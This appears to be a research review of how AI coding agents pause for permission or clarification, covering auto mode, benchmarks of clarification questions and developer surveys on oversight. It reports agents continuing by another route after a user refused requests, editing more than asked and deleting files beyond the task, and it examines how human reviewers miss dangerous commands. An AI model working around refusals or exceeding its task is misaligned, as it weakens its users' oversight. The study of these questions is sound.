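The trial is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers while approving prompts, but the 13.6% rate may not apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own code, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer working on a live database might take more care, or less because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its account doesn't include how often the testers refused harmless commands.

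People seem to catch many more threats when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players caught about two-thirds of the threats in 40,000 plays of an online game. Some prompts were ambiguous because players lacked context, and the players aren't a representative sample of developers. Even so, the gap suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on what people expect to see.

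The catch rate also isn't enough to estimate how many real requests are dangerous. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous requests and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of requests were dangerous. If they refused mainly because they preferred another approach, the dangerous share could be close to zero.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manually approved sessions will involve more dangerous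 work, which could raise their rate of harm even if users review that work well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that organisations check their users' attention by planting known errors to see whether users catch them. It also suggests looking for review times that shrink while approval rates stay constant, or that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. Claude Code's record of waiting time could be used to estimate review time, but a long wait may only mean that the user was away.

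### How a new default breaks the series

In March 2026, manual approval was still the default and auto mode was an optional preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that an administrator had to enable it first.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, and Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. The change required at least version 2.1.228 of the software on most systems and 2.1.233 on Windows. Version 2.1.283 later extended the default to interactive terminal sessions generally, which creates a second break in the data.

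Suppose an agent attempts the same 1,000 tool calls in the week before and the week after a team switches to auto mode. The team has a rule that pushing code to its shared repository always requires approval.

| Tool calls attempted | Number | Requests in Manual mode | Requests in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search project files | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit project files | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Run tests and builds | 180 | 180 | 0 |
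| Push code to the shared repository | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete files the task doesn't cover | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** | **10** |

In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks the ten deletions without asking the user. The request rate falls from 40% to 1% of tool calls, although the agent attempted the same actions. Someone who saw only this rate might conclude that the agent had become far more autonomous or far less cautious.

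The approval rate also changes. Suppose the user refuses 12 of the 400 requests in Manual mode, including two of the ten pushes, for an approval rate of 97%. In auto mode there are only ten requests, and the user refuses the same two pushes. The approval rate is now 80%, which makes the user look much stricter even though their decisions about pushes are the same.

A gradual rollout could make the break look like a steady decline, as with the relabelled refusals in version 2.1.216. Two companies using the same model could also report very different rates in September 2026 if one had an Enterprise plan and the other a Team plan.

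Auto mode can also affect other kinds of pause. Claude may ask a question in prose after an action is blocked, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. But Anthropic says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, so it could reduce questions as well as permission requests. The question rate that Baumann and colleagues measured stayed fairly steady through September, but that period includes only a few weeks after the change.

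Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and attributes this to fewer pauses. "Interruptions" seems to include permission prompts, so the figure isn't comparable with rates of user interruption. But it shows how much a setting can change how long an agent appears to work independently.

Kiro's reviewing feature has a similar effect. In the one-week internal test at Amazon, permission rules handled about 70% of actions and the reviewing model handled about 30%. The model sent about 2% of the actions it handled to the user, or about 0.6% of all actions. The earlier request rate was 15.8%, but that figure comes from a different group of users, and the 0.6% excludes any requests the rules may have caused.

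Reporting each permission mode separately removes the largest error, but the old and new Manual sessions still aren't comparable. After August, most people using Manual mode on the affected plans had chosen to keep it or had switched to it for a particular task. A better test is to run the same tasks in both modes, or to count the actions the agent attempts whether or not they produce a prompt.

### Automatic approval and interruptions as users gain experience

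Users also change their settings over time. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A new user who sees the agent about to edit the wrong file can answer "No" at the prompt, while an experienced user who has turned off prompts has to interrupt the agent instead.

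This explanation is plausible, but the change in settings is probably too small to account for the whole rise. Suppose interruption rates stayed constant within each kind of session and only the mix of sessions changed. Automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, so the total would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others. A difference that large seems unlikely.

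A rough estimate also suggests that lost refusals explain only part of the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user prompt led to around 10 actions. If Claude Code asked for permission as often as Kiro, and users refused 7% of requests, they would refuse about 11 requests per 100 turns. Moving another 20% of sessions to automatic approval would remove about two of those refusals. Even if both became interruptions, they would explain only half of the four-point rise. This estimate is only a guide because it combines data from two products.

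Selection could explain the rest of the pattern, or even all of it. For example, four in five new users might be casual users who approve automatically in 15% of sessions and interrupt 4% of turns, while the others are heavy users with rates of 40% and 9%. This mix would produce the new users' averages of 20% and 5%. If the casual users left before reaching 750 sessions, the averages would rise to 40% and 9% without anyone changing their behaviour.

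The study's time frame makes this a serious concern. It included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day. Such people probably differed from the typical new user from the start. They also reached high session counts later in the period, when the model and software had changed.

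Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Its default settings at the time also encouraged new users to approve each action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

In Anthropic's later study of expertise, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users it rated as experts at the task and about 5 for novices, a gap of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to a gap of about 41%. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but a similar adjustment could shrink the differences in automatic approval and interruptions.

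The best test would be to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th and compare similar tasks. If they interrupt the agent more often soon after turning off permission prompts, and less often when they turn them back on, interruptions are replacing prompts as a form of oversight. If they already interrupted often before turning prompts off, the better explanation is selection, meaning that users who interrupt often are also more likely to turn prompts off.

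Even if interruptions do replace permission prompts, they may not give the same protection. A permission prompt stops an action before it happens, while an interruption may come after the agent has already deleted a file. Interrupting also requires someone to be awake and watching. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

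People who do watch can still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, and some misinterpreted evidence of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers who watch and interrupt agents review approval requests less closely. If so, adding the two forms of oversight together would overstate the protection they provide.

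### What a permission-request count measures

For each type of action, let *n* be the number of attempts and *a* the share that requires approval. The total is then:

permission requests = sum of *n* × *a* over all types of action

The permission settings largely determine *a*. The task strongly influences *n*, since deploying a website requires riskier actions than explaining how it works. The model also affects *n*, but its effect can be small compared with the others. In the earlier example, a more cautious model that attempted five deletions instead of ten would reduce the count in Manual mode from 400 to 395, while switching to auto mode reduced it by 390.

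More caution can raise the count. If the model also ran the tests 60 more times to check its work, the total in Manual mode would rise to 455. A less cautious agent can also raise the count by trying to get around refusals, since each new attempt can produce another prompt. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach.

The number of permission requests therefore depends more on rules, defaults and task risk than on the model's caution. It is more useful for comparing models when the tasks, software version and permission rules are the same. Even then, the analyst needs to know what each request was for, because 60 extra test runs would raise the count as much as 60 attempted deletions.

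## Controlled tests of whether agents ask when they should

Researchers can build tasks for which they know whether a pause is warranted, which usage logs can't show. They take a complete task, delete part of it or make part of it vague, and let the agent question a simulated user, usually a second language model that can see the original. An agent with good judgment asks about the missing or vague part. Some tests also include complete tasks, which require no questions, so that researchers can measure missed and needless questions separately.

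### How the tests work

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses short programming problems with missing details. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem, such as how to break a tie between equal scores, and wrote the question that would recover each detail. This produced 419 incomplete tasks with 690 gaps. In each of up to six rounds, the model must reply with either one question or finished code. If its question matches one the students wrote, it receives the deleted detail. Otherwise it is told that nothing about that point is ambiguous. A language model decides which questions match, and its decisions agreed closely with people's on a sample (kappa of 0.89).

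*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a vague summary, and a simulated user had the original. Unlike the models in ClarifyCodeBench, the agents could explore the project's code and find some answers themselves.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 larger tasks, built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and questions a simulated client until it decides to stop. It then writes the software without further help, and passes only if the result meets every acceptance test. SWE-Clar has no tasks where questions would be needless, so it can measure only what agents fail to ask.

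### Missed and needless questions

Ambig-SWE separates the two errors most clearly. Each agent received issues in either complete or shortened form, chosen at random, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first few steps. They also tested three versions of the instructions. The neutral version told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate version told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and the strong version described asking as critical to success.

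The first number in each cell below is the share of shortened issues where the agent asked nothing (missed), and the second is the share of complete issues where it asked something (needless).

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
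| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

If half the issues are complete, Claude Sonnet 4 with strong instructions asks in about 43% of tasks and Llama with neutral instructions in about 45%. A log would show similar pause rates, even though nearly all of Claude's pauses come on issues that lack information and Llama asks slightly more often when the issue is complete.

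These models date from 2024 and 2025. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested newer ones on the 419 incomplete tasks from ClarifyCodeBench and 80 complete tasks, with a limit of five questions per task. With a simple prompt that let the model either ask or write code, all four models missed more than two-thirds of the gaps:

| Model | Gaps missed | Questions that found no new gap |
|---|---|---|
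| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Grok 4.5 | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 55% |

The right-hand column combines questions on complete tasks with misdirected or repeated questions on incomplete ones, so it doesn't show how often agents interrupt users who have left nothing out. The CONTRA study reports that rate for two coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenHands, both running the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked a needless question in 4 of the 80 complete tasks (5%) and OpenHands in 26 (32.5%). On the incomplete tasks, Claude Code missed 94% of the gaps and OpenHands 92%.

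The model was the same, so the harness probably explains most of the difference in needless questions. But Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, and these figures are weak evidence of how well it asks questions with them.

Models also tend to stop asking too early. The ClarifyCodeBench tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but in tasks with two gaps, it found both only 8% of the time. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions, averaging 0.24.

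In SWE-Clar, the average share of hidden requirements fully disclosed by the end of a conversation ranged from 34% to 54% across nine models. The agents could ask any number of questions and were instructed to clarify anything critical to delivery. An undisclosed requirement doesn't always mean the agent should have asked about it, because agents could infer some requirements from the supplied files. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 88.5% of all requirements but passed 67 of the 100 tasks, because a single failed requirement fails the task.

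### Whether more questions bring more success

Agents do much better on tasks that depend on information only the client has when they can ask for it. Li and colleagues ran two of their models on 100 tasks under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 tasks with no client, 49 with a client to question, and 75 with the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements.

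Those results compare asking with not being able to ask. Other experiments changed how often agents asked.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on underspecified tasks and scored each agent by the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 rarely used their own question tools. The researchers then added a second question tool, guidance on when to ask, and warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask".

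When ordered to ask, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt, and its score rose from 7% to 53%. The same order added only 0.9 questions per attempt for Claude Code, whose score reached 12%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and the researchers' tuning raised its score from 3% to 15% overall. Both agents' scores rose as they asked more, but every task lacked information. An order to ask would look less attractive if the test also included complete tasks and counted needless questions on them.

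Requiring an agent to ask questions can also reveal an ability it doesn't normally use. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when they were optional, but averaged six per task when they were required. All six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they had to ask. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on shortened issues then reached 89% of its rate on complete issues, and Llama's reached 54%.

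*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (Wu, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on examples of incomplete problems. On a benchmark of problems that needed clarification, the model asked for it in 64% of cases. Its rate of good questions was 52%, more than double that of the comparison models, and its coding performance remained competitive.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) describes CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. A simulated user answers them all at once, and a separate coding agent then works on the issue. CLARITI learned first from example questions, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded questions for being specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about the most useful kinds of information, especially error messages.

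The researchers tested it on 250 incomplete issues and removed some rewards to see what each contributed. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the gain in solved issues compared with asking no questions.

| Source of questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved | Questions per extra issue solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 39 |
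| CLARITI, learning from examples only | 1.5 | 24.2% | 83 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% | 125 |
| CLARITI without the reward for useful information | 2.2 | 32.0% | 23 |
| CLARITI with all rewards | 3.0 | 36.8% | 21 |
| None, but with the complete issue | 0 | 41.6% | – |

The number of questions is a poor guide to success here. CLARITI with all rewards asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and solved only three more issues out of 250. Two other versions asked a similar number of questions, 2.5 and 2.2 per issue, but one barely improved on asking nothing while the other recovered half of the lost performance.

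The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions led to more solved issues than those of the CLARITI version without the reward for answerable questions, even though 34% of the questions were answerable in both cases.

**Methods for choosing questions.** CONTRA filters a model's questions without changing the model. It generates many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or already answered. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups consistently produce different results, because otherwise the answer may not matter. It then uses the user's earlier answers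 to select from the questions that remain.

Like the ask-or-act rule, this requires that the answer to a question could change what the agent does. But CONTRA doesn't estimate how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the risk of a misplaced line break could justify a question as easily as the risk of a wrong total.

The CONTRA study compares it with two other methods. ClarifyGPT, introduced by Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, writes several programs from the same request and asks questions if they behave differently. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, separate the decision about whether information is missing from the work of writing code. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with the number of questions estimated from the published rates:

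| Method | Questions per task | Gaps missed | Questions that found no new gap | Incomplete tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.4 | 85% | 41% | 62.5% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 0.8 | 80% | 66% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 2.0 | 71% | 80% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 1.0 | 63% | 50% | 64.6% |

CONTRA found more than twice as many gaps as the simple prompt, but it raised the success rate by only about two percentage points, or fewer than ten tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, ClarifyGPT solved fewer tasks than the simple prompt (53.4% versus 56.1%).

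One possible reason is that the models often guessed correctly. The original problems are public, so a model may have seen the complete versions in training. Some deleted details also weren't needed. In one ClarifyCodeBench task, a program adds cards to a stack and removes them, and the researchers deleted a sentence stating that the stack never runs out. But the remaining text specifies that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations, so a careful reader could work this out. If a model didn't ask about the deleted detail, the benchmark would still count a missed question.

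Edwards and Schuster report better results for their own method on harder tasks. It solved 69.4% of the issues in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the collection that Ambig-SWE also uses. *Ask or Assume?* also reports that the method asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The CONTRA comparison isn't a fair test of that claim, because the developers of a competing method ran it and its short problems have no project code to explore.

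### Questions before and during coding

Li and colleagues also tested whether it matters when an agent asks. In one workflow, the agent finished questioning the client before it began to code. In the other, it could alternate between questions and coding. Two models attempted the same 100 tasks both ways:

| Tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Under both workflows | 19 | 10 |
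| Only with questions before coding | 30 | 29 |
| Only with questions during coding | 7 | 3 |
| Under neither | 44 | 58 |

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49 tasks when it asked its questions before coding and 26 when it could keep asking during coding. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39 and 13. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents also understood the requirements less well when they could keep asking. On separate questions about what the client wanted, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 72% to 59% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 73% to 51%.

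Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when they revise code and requirements together. Another possibility is that agents free to start coding asked fewer or less important questions. The published comparison doesn't include the number of questions in each workflow, so it can't separate the effect of asking late from that of asking less. It also covers only two of the nine models, both near the bottom of the main ranking.

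A cleaner test would give the agent the same answers at different times, as Gulati and colleagues did. In their experiment the benefit of an early answer depended on the task, so the large effect in SWE-Clar may not apply to small changes in existing code.

A log that only counts pauses doesn't record when they happen. Suppose two agents each ask four questions in a session with 100 tool calls, one before it edits any file and the other between edits. Their pause rates are the same whatever the denominator, but the second agent may have to rewrite code after each answer, or may build on assumptions that the client has already corrected.

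Claude Code's logs contain enough information to distinguish the two when the agent uses the question tool. An analyst could report the share of questions the agent asked before its first file edit and how much code it changed after each later answer.

Asking a question late can be reasonable. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that stopped taking input after that point would have missed the rest.

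### How far the results carry over to real use

**Asking questions has almost no downside in these tests.** A simulated user answers immediately and never loses concentration. Some benchmarks penalise extra questions in a separate score, but the task success rate doesn't reflect the burden on the user. If *c* is zero in the ask-or-act rule, the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt. The method with the highest success rate could therefore interrupt a real developer too often.

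If each question took a user two minutes to answer, the CLARITI results suggest that GPT-5's questions would take about 75 minutes of the user's time for each extra issue solved, compared with about 40 for CLARITI's. Answering several questions together would probably take less time, but a small fix might not be worth even 40 minutes.

**Simulated users are better informed than real clients and answer more accurately.** They work from a complete written specification, whereas a real client may not have decided yet. The simulated user in *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise answers from hidden records of the requirements. In SWE-Clar, a supervisor agent running the same model as the simulated client reviewed the client's replies before the coding agent saw them, a check that a real client's replies don't get. The supervisor caught and sent back about 300 wrong replies among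 the 4,418 first drafts, and most of these were corrected.

The simulated user in Ambig-SWE can reply that it lacks the requested information, but it has information about which files need changing, which many people who report bugs would not have. *ClarEval* (2026) checked its simulated user against a language-model judge, and they agreed in 193 of 200 cases. The check covered only the simulator's ability to recognise relevant questions, so it does not show whether the simulator behaves like a person.

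Tests with people are rare because they are expensive. Mu and colleagues first evaluated ClarifyGPT with ten human participants, then switched to simulated answers so they could test more models and tasks.

**Gaps created for a test differ from those in real issues.** Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real issues that experts had judged underspecified. The real ones contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem. A real issue can therefore look complete while lacking a crucial fact, and agents may miss more of these gaps than the tests suggest. But a developer who leaves out a detail may not care how the agent handles it, in which case the agent doesn't need to ask.

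**Tests contain far more incomplete tasks than everyday work might.** Half the issues in Ambig-SWE's detection test lacked information, as did 84% of the tasks in the CONTRA study. If incomplete tasks are rarer in practice, a larger share of an agent's questions will be unnecessary. In Ambig-SWE, 96% of the tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 asked with strong instructions were incomplete, compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate instructions. If only 5% of real tasks lacked information and the error rates stayed the same, those shares would fall to 59% and 17%. Most of Claude Sonnet 3.5's questions would then be unnecessary, even though it missed fewer necessary questions in the test.

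**These tests encourage questions.** SWE-Clar gives the agent a separate phase for talking to the client, and ClarifyCodeBench offers a choice between asking and writing code. In ordinary use, asking is one option among many, and some harnesses discourage it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models almost never asked unless explicitly prompted.

A visible question tool may also increase asking, but the evidence is mixed. The agents studied by Trinh and colleagues used the added tool much more than their own, but they received it together with stronger instructions. Another agent, OpenCode running GLM 5.1, had the added tool from the start and still rarely asked, so the tool alone was not enough, at least for that agent and model.

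The CONTRA team built a Claude Code plugin that looks for unstated decisions after the agent has finished. They tested it on 40 past changes to six Python projects, using the original commit messages as the requests. A separate run of the model that wrote the code then reviewed the changes without seeing the agent's report. The report and the review together listed 262 decisions, of which 116 (44%) appeared only in the review.

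Many of those decisions probably didn't warrant a question, and a language model identified them, so 44% isn't a rate of missed pauses. But it suggests that an agent asked to list its assumptions will leave out many of the choices it made. Unlike asking in advance, the plugin doesn't interrupt the user during the work, but the user may have to undo some of it afterwards.

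## What developers say agents should stop for

In controlled tests, researchers decide in advance which tasks call for a question. They can also judge an agent's pauses by asking developers when they want it to stop. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of 203 coding-agent users, provides the most detailed answers.

### The 2026 survey

The researchers recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026. They began with social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, then used Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, to reach people outside North America. Participants could receive $6.

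The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They excluded 251 because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes, when the pilot group had typically taken 24. Another excluded response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. Such strict screening may also have removed some honest but quick respondents.

About 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code, and half used agents every day. The survey therefore covers active users, and the researchers don't claim it represents developers in general.

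Respondents answered about the past month or their most recent typical month of work. They could choose several reasons for intervening and several points at which they wanted the agent to check in. The paper paraphrases these questions and uses "check-in" broadly, so the answers cover both clarification questions and permission requests. Respondents could also choose check-in points without the interruption to their work that a real check-in causes.

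In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Less common reasons were that the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

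Developers emphasized risk more when they said where they wanted a check-in. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted one before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Both preferences fit the ask-or-act rule, because ambiguity makes a wrong guess more likely and a change to production code makes a wrong guess more harmful.

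### Experience and preference

The researchers also tested whether developers want pauses at the points where they have had to intervene. They compared the answers of 196 people who had answered both questions:

| Reason for intervening | Check-in wanted | Among those who chose the reason | Among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
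| The agent changed more than requested | When the agent departs from the original plan | 59% | 34% |
| The agent used too much time or budget | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

These are three of the 14 statistically significant links among the 70 combinations of reasons and check-ins. The researchers conclude that developers want agents to pause where they have seen agents go wrong.

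Some people may choose more options in any list, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because it would probably have linked most of the 70 combinations, including unrelated ones. Preferences may also come first, which is harder to rule out. A developer who cares about keeping to a plan may notice departures sooner and intervene more often. The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it can't show which came first.

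Developers also want pauses for reasons other than having experienced a problem. Among those who didn't report intervening over misunderstood tasks, 40% still wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous. None of the links involving risky commands was statistically significant, which may mean many developers want protection from serious damage whether or not they have had to prevent it.

If preferences do follow experience, they are a poor guide to failures that users haven't encountered or noticed. A developer who has never received an unexpectedly large bill may not ask for a pause when token use rises, even if one would be worthwhile.

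### Watching the agent in 2025

The survey relies on what developers remember and choose to report. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) instead observed 19 Microsoft developers working with an agent in the code editor Cursor. The developers chose 33 open issues from open-source projects they had already contributed to, and sent the agent 269 prompts.

Participants followed the agent's work live for 84% of prompts and stopped it early in 11%. They stopped it in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as edits or commands, but in only 9% of shorter ones. One participant was uncomfortable with agent edits they couldn't track exactly. The agent also changed code after 38% of the prompts in which participants hadn't asked it to, which resembles the complaint about unrequested changes in the 2026 survey.

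The agent suggested a next step in 62% of its responses, but participants replied to only 7% of these suggestions. Kumar and colleagues think many suggestions were too vague or proposed moving on when the existing code still needed fixing. Most were probably offers of further work rather than pauses, but they show that users can ignore a prompt for input that comes at the wrong moment.

The 84% figure overstates how closely the developers watched, because the researchers used the same label for following the agent's steps and for waiting while it ran. The setting also encouraged attention. Participants knew a researcher was observing them and had to think aloud, and most had never used Cursor before.

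The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025 and later agents can work for much longer without help. It is also a share of prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the survey's 57%, which is a share of people who report a habit.

More recent observations suggest that developers now watch their agents only some of the time. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their own agents on their own projects. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from a "wait" stage, in which they planned another task, supervised another agent or did something unrelated. One said they sometimes just watch YouTube. Park and colleagues don't report how long developers waited, so the size of the change since 2025 is unknown.

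Pausing matters more when users aren't watching, because they are less likely to interrupt a mistake in time. But unnecessary pauses may also waste more time, because the agent waits longer for an answer.

### Preferences as a standard for judging pauses

Users' preferences can make a pause count more informative by showing which pauses they value. An agent that pauses ten times, eight of them at points its user asked for, serves that user better than one that pauses ten times over routine commands.

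Other surveys agree that many developers want some control without constant interruptions:

- Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analysed 1,535 written responses from 448 Microsoft developers. In 74% of responses, the highest level of autonomy the developer accepted still required approval before the AI's work took effect, or gave the AI a smaller role.
- In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved system changes.
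- In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a study of adjustable autonomy in coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

A single standard for all users would still fit many of them badly. In the 2026 survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Choudhuri and colleagues found clearer effects of the type of work, with developers accepting less autonomy for design than for coding. But all the factors they measured explained only about 7% of the variation, and allowing for other differences between individuals raised this to 49%. It therefore makes more sense to judge an agent against its own user's preferences than against the average developer's.

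In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks that weren't limited to coding. Each person tried confirming only at the end and confirming at intermediate points that a model had chosen to save time. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate confirmations, which also reduced the average completion time by 13.5%. This supports having some well-timed pauses rather than none until the end, but it doesn't show that more pauses are always better. In an earlier part of the study, one participant said that checking every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

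A user may also want a pause that isn't warranted. For example, a developer could ask for a check-in on every ambiguous instruction, even though the agent could resolve many of the ambiguities by reading the code. Other developers may not want more pauses. The 2026 survey included a question about what would make people give agents more autonomy, and 19% of the responses mentioned making mistakes reversible or limiting their damage. Either change would also make fewer pauses warranted.

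### Asking for check-ins and approving them unread

In the 2026 survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 65% wanted a check-in before critical changes. But 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. At least 29% of respondents must therefore both want check-ins before critical changes and often approve some actions without close review.

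Developers may review some kinds of requests more closely than others. The share who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. A developer could approve web searches automatically and still read every request that affects production. The researchers note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

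Developers who reviewed code carefully or knew of risks were not reliably more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't appear to fully explain it.

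People may also overestimate how closely they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents believed they read them carefully, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred the agent to ask each time. Yet one participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". In Anthropic's trial, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command shown in one of the prompts.

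A stated preference therefore shows where a user wants the chance to decide, but not whether the user will decide carefully. The form of the request may affect how carefully they decide. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

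### Tagging pauses in a log

An analyst can combine preferences with a pause count by tagging each event with the trigger that applied, if any. Suppose a developer wants the agent to stop for critical changes, ambiguous instructions and departures from the plan. An invented session on the online shop's discount codes might produce this log:

| What the agent did | Type of pause | Preferred trigger | User's response |
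|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the codes apply to sale items | Clarification question | Ambiguous instructions | Answered after 50 seconds |
| Asked to run the tests | Permission request | None | Approved after 1 second |
| Asked to run the tests again | Permission request | None | Approved after 1 second |
| Rewrote the tax calculation | No pause | Departure from the plan | Interrupted the agent |
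| Asked to change the live payment settings | Permission request | Critical change | Approved after 2 seconds |
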